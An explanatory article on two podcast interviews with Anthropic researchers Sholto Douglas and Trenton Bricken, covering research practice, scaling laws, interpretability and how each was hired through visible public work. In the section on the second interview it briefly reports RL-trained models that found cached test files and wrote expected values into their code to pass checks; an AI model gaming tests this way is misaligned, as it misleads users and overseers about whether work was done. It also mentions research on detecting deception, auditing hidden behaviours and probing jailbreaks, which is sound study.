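# Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken on the Dwarkesh Podcast: getting hired through visible public work

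## The two interviews and what they say about AI research

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken are AI researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2024 and 2025 they gave two long interviews to Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who talks mostly to AI researchers, economists and historians. They talked at length about how large language models work and how companies improve them, and also about careers. Both men were on the margins of the field until people at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) came across their work, and both urged listeners to do impressive work where such people can find it.

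That advice is based on a view of what research at these labs involves and what the labs are short of. Most of that view comes from the first interview.

### The speakers and the recordings

Patel published the first interview, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, on 28 March 2024, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's episode listing. It lasts more than three hours. At the time, Douglas worked at Google on Gemini, its family of language models. He mainly worked on inference, running a finished model to produce answers, and also advised on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Bricken worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. His web page from that period mentions a paused Harvard PhD and lists him as a core contributor to *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's October 2023 paper on interpretability.

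The second interview, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, came out on 22 May 2025. By then Douglas had moved to Anthropic to work on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding outcomes. Bricken was still working on interpretability.

Their jobs have changed since. In August 2026 Douglas and a colleague, Nicholas Marwell, recorded a conversation with the investor Joe Lonsdale, who released it on 2 October. The Chinese news site Huxiu published an abridged translation, *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), which introduces Douglas as a technical lead for RL. Bricken has finished his PhD and joined Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he works on getting Claude to audit for misalignment automatically, according to *Trenton Bricken*, an undated profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

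Patel ended the 2025 episode notes by promising a third interview the next year, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The three recorded one other episode, *AMA*, in which the two researchers put listeners' questions to Patel on the day his book *The Scaling Era* came out. He says in it that much of the podcast's material reaches him through a group chat with these two and a few others. The interviews are therefore conversations among friends about work that Google and Anthropic mostly keep private. Patel pushes back, sometimes hard, but he can't independently see what happens inside the labs.

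### How a large-model team does research

In 2024, Douglas described a day's work as a loop in which a researcher has an idea, tries it on models of increasing size, and works out what went wrong. He found it hard to choose which ideas to pursue when the evidence was poor, a judgement researchers call "taste". Most researchers already have long lists of ideas, and writing the code is seldom the hard part.

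The evidence is poor because nobody can afford to try every idea on a full-sized model. Instead, a team trains a series of small models, plots their performance against compute (the computing power used in training), and extends the fitted curve, called a scaling law. OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows dots with a smooth line through them, but Douglas argued that nobody knows beforehand whether the trend will continue for a new design. Some changes improve a small model but make a large one worse.

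A design change that helps in small tests can hurt at larger scale, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the standard design's error falls with compute C as C^−0.050, and a modified design's error falls as 0.95 × C^−0.045, where C = 1 is the smallest test. The modified design's error starts 5% lower and is still almost 3% lower at a hundred times the compute, so a researcher who stopped there would probably adopt it. But its error falls slightly more slowly, and beyond about 28,500 times the starting compute it is higher than the standard design's. To spot the problem early, the researcher would have to measure a very small difference in slope from a few noisy runs.

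In Douglas's account, good researchers therefore work backwards from a fault they want to fix in the model, and large runs matter partly because they expose the faults to work on next. He had often seen people arrive from an academic speciality and apply its methods to every problem. His strongest colleagues borrowed from RL and optimisation theory, understood the underlying computer systems, and dropped a favourite method when the problem needed another. They also ran small experiments extremely fast. Bricken agreed about speed. His team, under Chris Olah, had far more ideas than it could test, so the useful skill was to run an experiment, read the result, and choose ruthlessly what to do next.

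Large teams make this harder because a code base that supports many researchers at once is complicated. Douglas had heard that Alec Radford, who did much of OpenAI's pioneering work, instead experiments mostly in a simple notebook and lets someone else turn the result into production code.

These are two successful people's impressions of their best colleagues. Neither compared those colleagues with researchers who iterated just as fast but did not succeed, so the habits may be common among unsuccessful researchers too.

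Douglas attributed part of his usefulness at Google to knowing both algorithms and hardware. Hardware limits which algorithms are worth trying, and chip designers have to guess which algorithms people will want in three years. His remarks about long inputs are an example. Language models use an operation called attention, which compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with the others in the input. The computation this requires grows with the square of the input's length, and many people thought this ruled out very long inputs. Douglas objected that in typical models the dense blocks between attention steps require more computation.

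The arithmetic for a standard layer supports him and shows why someone who knew only that attention is quadratic would have given up too early. With n tokens and a model of width d, attention's comparisons take about 2 × n × d multiplications per token, and a dense block four times as wide as the model takes 8d². The two are equal when n = 4d. For a width of 8,000, attention therefore takes less computation than the dense block until the input reaches 32,000 tokens. When the model generates text, each new token is compared with the stored ones once, so the computation per step grows only in proportion to length.

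### Compute, taste and engineers

The two guests disagreed about what holds research back. Douglas said compute and taste limited the Gemini programme more than engineering effort did. He used this to explain why Google, with something under 200,000 staff, could not simply put thousands more engineers on Gemini if the work was so valuable. Bricken cut in that this was true of the Gemini team, but he said interpretability research badly needed talented engineers and their shortage was a big bottleneck.

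Both can be right. Testing a change to Gemini's training means training models, and each run uses chips that other runs need. Much interpretability work examines a model that already exists, so adding a researcher may produce results sooner. The difference matters to an outsider, who can show engineering skill from home far more easily than good judgment about how to use a large company's compute.

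Patel asked how much faster research would go with ten times the chips. Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would move about five times faster, and Patel called that an elasticity of 0.5, which is five divided by ten. But an elasticity is an exponent. If speed grows as compute to the power α, then 10^α = 5, and α = log 5 / log 10, or about 0.70. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute would make research only 3.2 times faster. With 0.70, doubling the compute makes research 1.6 times faster, and doubling the speed takes about 2.7 times the compute. However, Douglas's figure was an offhand estimate for one programme, and it doesn't show that the exponent stays constant.

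Patel then asked why labs don't take more compute from the big training runs if it is so valuable for experiments. Douglas replied that the big runs also provide information. A team that tested only small models could spend months on improvements that stop working at scale without ever finding out.

Demand for compute has grown a great deal since then. In early October 2026 Huxiu reported that Anthropic had signed at least $518 billion of long-term commitments for cloud services, computing and infrastructure. That money also pays for serving customers, so it doesn't directly measure how short of compute the researchers are. Expectations about the cost of a single training run have also changed. In 2024 Douglas thought private companies might pay for runs of up to $100 billion, but that a trillion-dollar run would more likely fall to a national consortium. By 2026 Marwell was describing future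 runs costing $10 billion, $100 billion or even $1 trillion as investments that a frontier company has to recover.

### Superposition and dictionary learning

Bricken's field starts from the problem that a single neuron, the basic unit of computation in a neural network, often responds to unrelated things. He gave the example of one that fires for Chinese text, fish, trees and the full stops in web addresses. He favoured an explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in its activations, the numbers its neurons produce.

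A toy case with two neurons and three concepts shows the trick. Give each concept an arrow on a flat page, 120 degrees from the other two:

- fish: (1, 0)
- tree: (−0.5, 0.87)
- full stop: (−0.5, −0.87)

When only "fish" is present, the activations are (1, 0). Measuring them along each arrow gives 1 for fish and −0.5 for the other two concepts, so if the network ignores negative values, it reads the concept perfectly. But the first neuron changes for all three concepts, so a researcher learns little by looking at it alone. When fish and tree appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and each concept reads 0.5 instead of 1. If each concept appears independently in one input out of a hundred, two or more coincide only about three times in ten thousand, so the network can represent a third concept with few such errors. Superposition is therefore useful when there are many concepts and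 each is rare, which Bricken thought was true of text from the internet.

Dictionary learning tries to undo the packing by re-expressing the activations in a larger set of features, rebuilding the original numbers with few features switched on. In symbols, it minimises ‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where x is the activations, D holds the feature directions, f is how strongly each feature is on, and λ sets the penalty for using many. In the toy case the three arrows add up to zero, so "fish 1, tree 1" rebuilds (0.5, 0.87) exactly, but so does "fish 2, tree 2, full stop 1". The penalty favours the first, which is correct. In a real model the method also has to learn the directions, and there is no known set of correct features to check them against.

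Bricken conceded that the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. A small one has a feature for birds, while a larger one has separate features for ravens, eagles and sparrows. When Patel asked what would convince him that the whole approach was wrong, Bricken said one sign that an experiment could detect would be a feature that seems to stand for something, such as marriage, but doesn't change the model's output when researchers increase its activation. He also allowed that some concepts may lie along a continuous surface, in which case a list of separate features would describe them badly.

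### What the second interview added

In Patel's second interview, Douglas said the biggest change of the year was that RL on language models had finally worked, with conclusive results in competitive programming and mathematics. Earlier training relied on people comparing pairs of answers, but people are unreliable judges and tend, for instance, to prefer the longer answer. The newer method gives a reward when a computer can confirm the result, such as a correct answer to a math problem or code that passes its tests. Software improved fastest because so much of it can be checked this way. Models can still pass these checks without solving the problem, and Douglas described some that found the cached test files and wrote the expected values into their code.

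Patel raised a Tsinghua University paper which found that an ordinary pre-trained model, given enough tries, solves problems as well as one that has been through RL, so the training may add nothing new. For example, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred (1 − 0.99^100). RL that raised its single-try success rate to 63% would save ninety-nine tries without enabling it to solve any new problems. Douglas answered that the paper probably used far too little RL compute to settle the question, and that DeepMind's Go and chess programs had learned from reward alone to play better than any human. But he acknowledged that Go always provides some reward because one side always wins, whereas a language model has to solve its task occasionally before it can learn anything.

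The episode also covered how researchers trace a model's computations. Beyond listing features, they study how the model's parts act on one another to produce an answer. A circuit is a set of parts that does one job. The simplest one Bricken described in 2024 was the induction head. When "Mr" appears again in a text that has mentioned "Mr Dursley", the induction head finds the earlier "Mr" and predicts the word that followed it. Researchers check such an explanation by switching the part off and seeing whether the output changes. This test can mislead because other parts of the model may take over the job, as happens when researchers disable a well-studied circuit that identifies who receives an object in a sentence.

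Bricken hoped that this work would eventually let people catch deception by flagging suspicious features while a model wrote a large piece of code. Patel doubted it because backup circuits might escape notice and the labels might be wrong. Bricken replied in part that models would have to do much of the labelling and experimenting themselves. His own work soon moved in that direction. In July 2025, two months after the second interview, Anthropic published a post on auditing agents with Bricken as first author. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, cites that post.

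### The junior-engineer forecast

In 2024, Douglas and Bricken both said that AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, were weak because they were unreliable. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row only 35% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes all ten 90% of the time. A year later, Bricken still blamed reliability, but Douglas had changed his mind. He now thought agents could handle hard problems that were narrow and well defined, but struggled with vague ones or with changes spread across many files.

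Douglas then predicted that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of quite competent independent work.

Douglas's forecast came true. In the August 2026 conversation, he said he could leave a model alone with one or two days' work and have it move a project forward, much as a junior team member would, and that several were working as he spoke. Eighteen months earlier, he was still writing nearly all his code line by line. August is three months past his deadline, so his account doesn't establish that agents could do this by May. The evidence also comes from Douglas himself, who was describing his employer's product. His forecast allowed for as little as a couple of hours' work, a much lower standard than a day's, but the agents he described meet the higher standard.

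In the same conversation, one of the two Anthropic guests was asked what a new graduate should do and said that choosing which problems to solve may become the central skill. Douglas had said much the same about research at Google in 2024, when he still had to write the code as well as choose the problems.

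## First-hand accounts of how Douglas, Bricken and others were hired

In the 2024 interview, Douglas and Bricken each told Patel how a lab came to hire them. Douglas's story better fits their advice about working in public, because the engineer who recruited him had never met him and first came across him online.

### Douglas's route to Google

Douglas studied mechatronic engineering at the University of Sydney and hoped to research robotics and RL in the United States, but the graduate programmes he wanted turned him down. He went to work for the consultancy McKinsey. He opened his cover letter by saying that he wanted to learn what people do so that he could understand how to automate it. He credits the job with teaching him not to take no for an answer.

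He kept doing research in his spare time, from 10pm to 2am almost every night and for at least six to eight hours on each weekend day. That adds up to about 32 to 44 hours a week, depending on whether he also worked late at weekends, which is close to a second full-time job. He didn't say how long he kept this up.

Douglas had no graduate degree, but he had some research training in the subject he was writing about. In an old profile on his website, he names two academics who advised him at Sydney and lists internships at the Australian Centre for Field Robotics and the Chinese retailer JD.com.

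He then changed subject after reading an essay on the scaling hypothesis by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was among the first to foresee the scaling of language models. The essay convinced him that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large models that handle images as well as text. He needed chips for that, and Google gave him free time on its TPUs through a programme for outside researchers.

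Douglas asked technical questions online about the hard problem of training a large model efficiently on many TPUs, and James Bradbury, then at Google, saw some of them. According to Douglas, Bradbury thought he already knew everyone in the world who was asking such questions, and wanted to know who this was. He looked at the robotics work on Douglas's blog, got in touch, and asked whether Douglas would like to explore working at Google. Bradbury, who has since moved to Anthropic, doesn't seem to have published his own account, so Douglas is the only source for his reasons.

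### What was on the blog

In posts from December 2020 and March 2021 that are still online, Douglas describes an attempt with Tristan Frizza to reproduce and extend research from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), Lynch, Khansari and colleagues had trained a robot on recordings of people steering it freely. Such "play" is easy to collect because nobody has to label tasks or reset the scene.

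Any stretch of the recording can serve as a training example. Its last moment becomes the goal, and the model learns to reproduce the actions that led there. Suppose an hour of play contains 108,000 steps, at 30 a second. Almost any step can begin a stretch of 16 to 32 steps, so the hour yields about 1.8 million overlapping examples.

The difficulty is that a robot can usually reach a goal in several ways. One network, the encoder, therefore summarises the route a person took, while another, the planner, receives only the start and the goal and predicts the summary. Training minimises E + βD, where E is the error in the reproduced actions, D is the gap between the two summaries, and β sets the weight given to D. The summaries stop carrying information about the route if β is too large, and the planner never learns to match the encoder's summaries if β is too small.

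Much of the writing is about things that went wrong. Douglas wrote in *Transfer learning from play and language* (2020) that the project began as a university class assignment, which failed because saving camera images took a varying amount of time. Each recorded action therefore also lasted for a varying time, and the model couldn't learn what an action would do. The pair spent weeks trying to improve the algorithm before they discovered this. By the following March they had a version that worked. Douglas reported in *Transfer Learning from Play and Language* (2021) that the model with the lowest overall training error, with β at 0.0003, kept disturbing other objects on the way to its goal and did worse on the robot's tasks than a model with β at 0.00003.

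They had also been stopping their training runs too early, because the free computing sessions they used at first typically timed out just before the model began to improve again. Douglas captioned his best video "slightly cherry picked" and gave the average success rate beside it, about 11 steps out of 13.

A stranger at a lab could learn a good deal from these posts. The ideas were mostly other people's, but the posts show someone tracing a bad result to its cause, a habit Douglas later praised in his best colleagues at Google.

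The posts also show that Douglas had help. He wrote that he and Frizza worked "hand in hand", and he thanked Corey Lynch, Suraj Nair and Eric Jang for answering their questions. Lynch was first author on the Google paper and had suggested a better way to test the pair's main idea. Jang co-led a Google Brain robotics team of more than 20 people. So Douglas was already in touch with leading researchers when he wrote the posts. He didn't tell Patel whether any of them had mentioned him to Bradbury.

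Douglas has described the blog's importance differently at different times. In the three friends' 2025 AMA, Patel wondered whether the two researchers' blogs had helped them get hired, and Douglas called them only "somewhat relevant". Later that year, in The MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth*, he explained why great blog posts sometimes matter more than PhDs in AI research. The 2024 story is consistent with both remarks, since the questions about TPUs caught Bradbury's attention and the blog gave him a way to check who was asking.

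### Bradbury's experiment

Douglas learned afterwards that Google had hired him as an experiment. Bradbury and a manager named Brennan wanted to see what would happen if someone with great enthusiasm and initiative worked with some of the best engineers Bradbury knew. These included Bradbury himself, Anselm Levskaya, and Reiner Pope, who has since left to start a chip company.

Douglas described the first two or three months as formative. His mentors taught him how hardware and algorithms constrain each other, and this knowledge later made him useful to both the pre-training team and the chip designers. He said few people are comfortable working in both areas. At Google he could also sit down with specialists in either and ask them everything they knew.

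Patel thought this might work better than hiring someone from a graduate programme, since a newcomer who learns every layer at once hasn't spent years committed to one method. Douglas agreed that a fresh perspective helped, but added that he had read widely before he was hired. He read papers on language, vision and robotics while studying on his own at night, and began to notice the same patterns in all three. He reads much less widely now that he works in the field.

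It is hard to tell from Douglas's success how good Bradbury's signal was, because Douglas had months of close teaching from excellent engineers, and others might have done well with the same teaching. He said that Google has thousands of engineers, probably tens of thousands, who would match him on a well-defined task, and that many might do it much better. He attributed his impact to picking neglected problems and pushing them through, sometimes by taking an argument to senior people. He got to know some of those people, including Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, partly by coming to the office when few others did.

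The arrangement would also be hard to repeat on a large scale. A mentor who gave each newcomer two or three months, one at a time, could train only four to six a year, and Douglas had at least three mentors. Patel similarly said that the method depends on people whose time is extremely valuable, but he thought labs should do it widely anyway.

### Bricken's chance meeting

Bricken called his route serendipitous. Harvard had admitted him to work on machine learning for protein design, but in his first year he cancelled his laboratory rotations, the trial periods in which new students choose a supervisor, and worked without one. He said he had no business being in computational neuroscience, but at 22 he wrote a paper that mapped the cerebellum, a part of the brain, onto the attention operation in language models.

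Bricken's next project was on networks in which few neurons are active at once, an idea borrowed from the brain. He happened to mention it when he joined a group conversation at a conference, and Tristan Hume of Anthropic was in the group. Anthropic was then working on SoLU, a change to a network's neurons that also left fewer of them active at once, in the hope that each neuron would be easier to interpret. Bricken sent Hume drafts of his paper, became his resident (a trainee researcher), and then got a permanent job.

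During the same period, Bricken was a visiting researcher at Berkeley with Bruno Olshausen, who did the founding work on dictionary learning, also known as sparse coding. By the time Bricken joined the team, his own research was already similar to theirs.

This is weak support for the advice to work in public. Bricken's research clearly mattered, but Hume learned of it in a conversation and judged it from drafts that Bricken shared privately. Bricken's published paper may have made him more credible, though he didn't say so. Like Douglas, he had a finished piece of work that was close to a problem the lab already cared about and that one employee was able to assess.

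Bricken thought he would probably have applied to Anthropic anyway, but at least a year later. In March 2024 he had worked there for about a year and a half, so he must have joined around autumn 2022, when the interpretability team had five people. With a year's delay, he would have applied around the time the team published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Even if Anthropic had hired him, he would have missed most of the work that made him known.

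### Enrique and Chris Olah

When Patel asked whether Bradbury had repeated the experiment, Douglas said yes and named his closest collaborator, Enrique, who never went to university and whom Douglas considers the stronger engineer. Enrique moved to the team from Google's search division, so his colleagues could already see his work. His move shows a team ignoring credentials, but not a lab finding a stranger through work posted online.

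Douglas also passed on a story from Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers. Dean said that one of the most important hires he ever made was Chris Olah, who got in touch by cold email and had no formal background in machine learning. Olah later led Bricken's team at Anthropic, and Fortune's *Who is Chris Olah?* (2026) describes him as a co-founder of the company.

Olah describes more steps in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He tells the host, Rob Wiblin, that he left university to support an acquaintance who was on trial and later acquitted. He then won a Thiel Fellowship for young people, which gave him $100,000 over two years to pursue his own projects. He spent about a year on 3D printers before Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, drew him into the subject through a seminar. Nielsen treated him much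 like a graduate student for six months to a year.

Olah only then started emailing labs to ask whether he could visit. He spent about a week on an email to Yoshua Bengio, who had advertised for PhD students, and got a place, which he didn't take up. He gave talks to several research groups about results he calls "very modestly interesting". After he spoke at Google, Dean offered him an internship that lasted two years.

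Dean's version is compatible with this, since the emails led to visits. But Olah had been through something like an apprenticeship and presented his research in person before Dean took him on, and Dean's first offer was an internship. Google Brain had only about 30 people then. Olah said the field's small size and rapid growth made it easier to enter.

He also thinks that almost everyone who writes to ask him about skipping university should go, because few people work hard for long without outside pressure. His test is whether someone has already finished a large project on their own initiative. Skipping university left him with fewer friendships, and because nearly all US work visas require a degree, he had to qualify for one reserved for people of "extraordinary ability". The fellowship gave him money and outside backing, which led the adults around him to drop their objections to his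 plans.

He is more encouraging about cold emails. He says 99% of those he receives are terrible, so a good one can easily be the best he sees that week. He advises choosing a researcher whose work the sender really wants to join, preferably someone less famous, and showing detailed knowledge of that work. A general request for a half-hour call about getting into machine learning will probably go unanswered. The approach he describes resembles how Douglas got answers from Google's robotics researchers while rebuilding their system.

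### Luck, effort and the people who went unnoticed

Asked why he had contributed so much in so little time, Bricken first credited luck, then mentioned a safety net that let him take risks. Patel remarked that successful people often attribute their own careers to chance but see other people's success as inevitable. Douglas answered that people can partly manufacture luck, for example by going to conferences. His independent projects were his way of doing something meaningful enough for somebody to notice. Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, similarly told Wiblin that his success was "mostly luck" but that he had also tried to maximise his "luck surface area".

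The argument holds if each public piece of work has an independent chance of reaching someone who can hire its author. If that chance is 2%, ten pieces give an 18% chance of at least one success and fifty give 64%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the same person makes every piece. Suppose half of those who try have a 4% chance with each piece, and the other half have none because their work isn't good enough or is on a subject no lab cares about. The average chance per piece is still 2%, but after fifty pieces only about 44% of people have succeeded. Someone who has tried fifty times without a reply is probably in the second group and should change what they are making.

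Making more attempts also takes time and money. Douglas worked late nights, but he also had a salary and free chips. Bricken had his safety net, and Olah had the fellowship. Someone equally able who had children or a second job might not be able to work 40 unpaid hours a week.

A more serious problem is that Patel interviewed people whom labs had hired. Their stories can show that visible work was common among people who got in, but a listener deciding whether to copy them needs to know what share of the people who do such work get in. Suppose a lab hires 100 of the 20,000 people who want to work there, and 80 of the 100 had done visible work. If 2,000 of the 20,000 had done it, the lab hired 4% of them and 0.11% of the rest, a 36-fold difference. If 16,000 had done it, the lab hired 0.5% of each group, so people who had done visible work were no more likely to be hired. The 80 people's stories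 would sound the same in both cases. Even a large gap wouldn't prove that visibility was the cause, because able and driven people are more likely both to publish work and to interview well.

Douglas believes that good work rarely goes unnoticed. In the AMA he said that high-quality, in-depth writing on AI almost always gets shared on Twitter and read. Patel supported him with a story about a famous blogger who finds an undiscovered writer about once a year and estimates that everyone else finds that writer within about a week. Patel concluded that the search for talent is efficient. The story suggests that attention spreads fast once it starts, but it covers only writers who were found, so we can't tell from it how many equally good writers never were.

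These accounts rarely include the number of people who tried, but Wiblin's account of Nanda does. Nanda has mentored 50 junior researchers, and seven of them now work at major AI companies. That is 14% of a group who already had a well-known mentor. It isn't a success rate, because some of the others may still be studying or may have preferred to work elsewhere, but it is more informative than hearing only from the seven.

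Patel also asked in the AMA whether a newcomer could still get noticed by fixing an open issue (a bug report or request) on the code-sharing site GitHub. "That's still what we look for in hiring," Douglas replied. He said this in 2025, before he could leave an agent alone with a day or two of work. A fix alone now reveals less about the person who submits it, because an agent may have written it.

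Both men had contacts but still had to pass the usual tests. Bricken told Patel in 2024 that he had to go through Anthropic's entire hiring process, and Douglas said everyone does. Patel called this stupid because a recruiter with good taste should be able to act on that taste. Douglas defended the interviews as a guard against bias. Bricken gave a more practical reason, which was that some people seem great and then turn out to be unable to code.

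## The public work they praised and the problems they set

In 2024, Patel suggested that many listeners picture hiring as an orderly process in which they apply through a jobs page and the company assesses them accurately. Douglas answered that people at the labs look for the drive to put yourself forward and the ability to do something at a world-class level. He later added caring "an unbelievable amount", because people who care check every detail. Bricken repeated a friend's remark that it can be surprisingly quick to become world-class at something, since most people aren't trying very hard.

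Douglas praised two examples of public work, a paper by Andy Jones and a guide by Simon Boehm. Both men now work at Anthropic, and neither needed a lab's resources to do the work.

### Jones's board games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) asked whether scaling laws apply to the difficulty of a problem as well as the size of a model, so that results on an easy task predict results on a hard one. He chose Hex, a game with simple rules. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. A wider board makes the game harder.

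Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play. The network suggests moves, a search of possible continuations improves on them, and the network trains on the improved moves. Training took about 500 hours of computation on rented gaming graphics cards, which would cost about $150 at 30 cents an hour.

He measured strength in Elo, the chess rating system, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. With perfect play at zero, his fitted curve between random and perfect play was roughly

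Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

where C is the number of operations used in training and b is the width of the board. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 500 points. Each extra row costs 430 points, and winning them back takes 10^(430/510), or about seven times the compute. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 adds six rows, so perfect play needs more than 100,000 times as much. Curves fitted only to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank rapidly as Jones included more board sizes.

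Jones then tested an idea from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. A network plays better if it searches further before each move, so compute can improve its play either in training or during the game. Jones found that with ten times the training compute, a network needed about one-fifteenth of the search to play equally well. If it had needed to examine 60 positions per move, it would now need only about four.

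Whether that trade saves compute overall depends on how much the network will play. Suppose training takes T compute and all the searching the network will ever do takes X. Ten times the training changes the total from T + X to 10T + X/15, which is lower only if X is more than about 9.6 times T. AI companies face a similar choice, because a language model uses compute in training and again whenever someone runs it. Bricken told Patel in 2025 that labs used to weigh a bigger model against more training data, but that the compute needed to run the finished model had become another huge factor.

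Jones found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three, and he wanted to know whether other games behaved similarly. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. They gave each player a playing strength γ, where player 1 beats player 2 with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). A slope of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute means that γ grows as C^1.25, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about 70% of games. This evidence comes only from board games with exact rules and a clear winner, so it doesn't settle how RL scales for language models.

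A recruiter who read the paper could see that Jones had written his own fast version of AlphaZero, which learned near-perfect 9×9 Hex in about three hours on one graphics card. He had also published his code, models and data. Perhaps more impressively, he had taken a question that mattered to the labs and found a version small enough to answer on gaming hardware.

As Douglas understood it, Anthropic and OpenAI both desperately wanted to hire Jones as soon as the paper came out. The dates are consistent with this, since the paper appeared in April 2021 and by November Jones was recruiting for Anthropic in a post called *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. But some people at the labs knew about the work before he published it. Jones thanked Kaplan for his input, along with Jan Leike and Jacob Hilton, both then at OpenAI. He also had funding from Survival & Flourishing, so he was not entirely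 unknown or working only in his spare time.

### Boehm's guide to matrix multiplication

*How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022) describes how Boehm wrote a kernel, a small program for a graphics chip (GPU), from scratch to multiply one grid of numbers by another. This operation accounts for almost all the computation in a large model. He wrote the kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its chips, and measured each version against cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library.

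Boehm first calculated how fast the multiplication could run. Multiplying two 4,092-by-4,092 grids of numbers takes about 137 billion operations, but the chip has to move only 268 megabytes to and from its main memory. On his card, the arithmetic should take 4.5 milliseconds and the memory traffic 0.34 milliseconds. His first version took about half a second. Without caching, it would have had to fetch 548 gigabytes, and most of the guide is about fetching less.

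A GPU runs thousands of threads, or strands of a program, at once. Boehm's main changes concern how they share the work:

| Version | Main change | Share of cuBLAS's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Each thread computes one entry of the result | 1.3% |
| Coalesced reads | Neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, so the chip can combine the reads | 8.5% |
| Shared memory | Threads copy blocks of data into fast on-chip memory and reuse them | 12.8% |
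| One-dimensional tiling | Each thread computes 8 entries | 36.5% |
| Two-dimensional tiling | Each thread computes an 8×8 block of entries | 68.7% |
| Vectorised access | One instruction loads four numbers | 78.4% |
| Autotuning | A script tries about 400 combinations of block sizes | 84.8% |
| Warp tiling | The work matches the groups of 32 threads that the hardware schedules together | 93.7% |

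Tiling helped most. A thread that computes a single entry reads two numbers for every multiplication. A thread that computes an 8×8 block reads eight numbers from each grid and combines them in 64 multiplications, so it reads one number for every four multiplications.

Boehm was open about what went wrong. He left out two slower versions, removed an optimisation that had no effect, and admitted that he couldn't explain why certain block sizes worked best. His kernel did poorly on small grids, for which cuBLAS has many specialised kernels. He also used only 32-bit arithmetic, whereas cuBLAS can run 2.5 to 3.5 times faster at lower precision by using the chip's dedicated matrix hardware. The first six kernels took him two weekends, and the remaining gains took four more.

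Douglas admired the guide as the reference on its subject. "World-class" can't have meant the fastest here, because NVIDIA's library was still faster. Similarly, Jones's best networks only matched MoHex, a program that already played perfectly on boards up to 9×9. An outsider is more likely to produce the best explanation of a problem, or the neatest small experiment on it, than to outperform a large company's engineers.

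Douglas said he thought work like Boehm's would immediately make a lab want to interview or hire its author. He was giving his opinion of the guide, not describing how Anthropic hired Boehm. Boehm's home page mentions his job on Anthropic's performance team but doesn't explain how he got it. He had previously worked on software that simulates learning in the mammal brain, and written about fast multiplication on ordinary processors, training models across many machines, and his own compiler for decision trees. Any of these might have interested a recruiter. The guide now ends with an invitation to join his team under Tristan Hume, who had earlier taken on Bricken as a resident.

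### The problems they offered listeners

In 2024, Douglas suggested a project on Mixtral, a freely downloadable model from the French company Mistral. Each layer of Mixtral contains eight sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to two of them. Mistral's researchers hadn't found experts that specialised in recognisable subjects, such as chemistry. Douglas suspected that some specialisation existed, because Google researchers had found a clear "dog expert" in an image model.

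The categories might have been too broad. If one expert handled biology papers and another handled mathematics, a test that grouped all scientific papers together could show both being used equally. Bricken added that single neurons would be hard to interpret because of superposition. Douglas therefore proposed using the methods of Bricken's team. A listener could split Mixtral's activations into features with dictionary learning and record which experts the router chose when each feature was active. If the router divided tokens evenly, each expert would receive about 25% of them. If one expert received a much higher share when a particular feature was active, that would suggest specialisation, and the listener could then switch off that expert to see what the model lost.

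Bricken also wanted outsiders to find out how features are arranged in relation to one another, and whether a model trained on images of handwritten digits has separate features at all. He joked that listeners would solve any problem mentioned on the podcast, as they had with the Vesuvius Challenge, a prize for reading burnt Roman scrolls. A 21-year-old had made progress on the scrolls with an old gaming graphics card, and Patel wondered why he himself hadn't tried.

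In the 2025 interview, Douglas recommended papers that built on Jones's by finding scaling laws for RL on language models. With language models, unlike with Hex, a small model may never succeed at a task and so get no reward to learn from, while a very large one produces each attempt slowly. Researchers want to know which size learns most from a given set of tasks and amount of compute.

Douglas also wanted someone to look deeply into whether RL teaches a model anything new, a question Patel had raised with the Tsinghua paper. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose a model initially solves each problem in 1% of its tries. After RL, it solves half the problems in 60% of tries and never solves the other half. The trained model does better with one try, 30% against 1%, but with 100 tries the original leads by 63% to 50%. RL would have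 made the model more reliable but narrower. Proving that RL has added an ability is harder, because the original model might succeed extremely rarely. Even 300,000 failures in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is below about one in 100,000.

Bricken proposed model diffing, or comparing a model's internals before and after a change such as further training. He was also curious about the error in dictionary learning, which is the part of a model's activations that the known features don't capture. When a jailbreak prompt defeats a model's safety training, the cause might lie in the features or in the error. A researcher could delete the error and try the prompt again. If the jailbreak then failed, the error might have been responsible, but deleting it also damages the model's ordinary behaviour, so the researcher would need to test harmless prompts as well.

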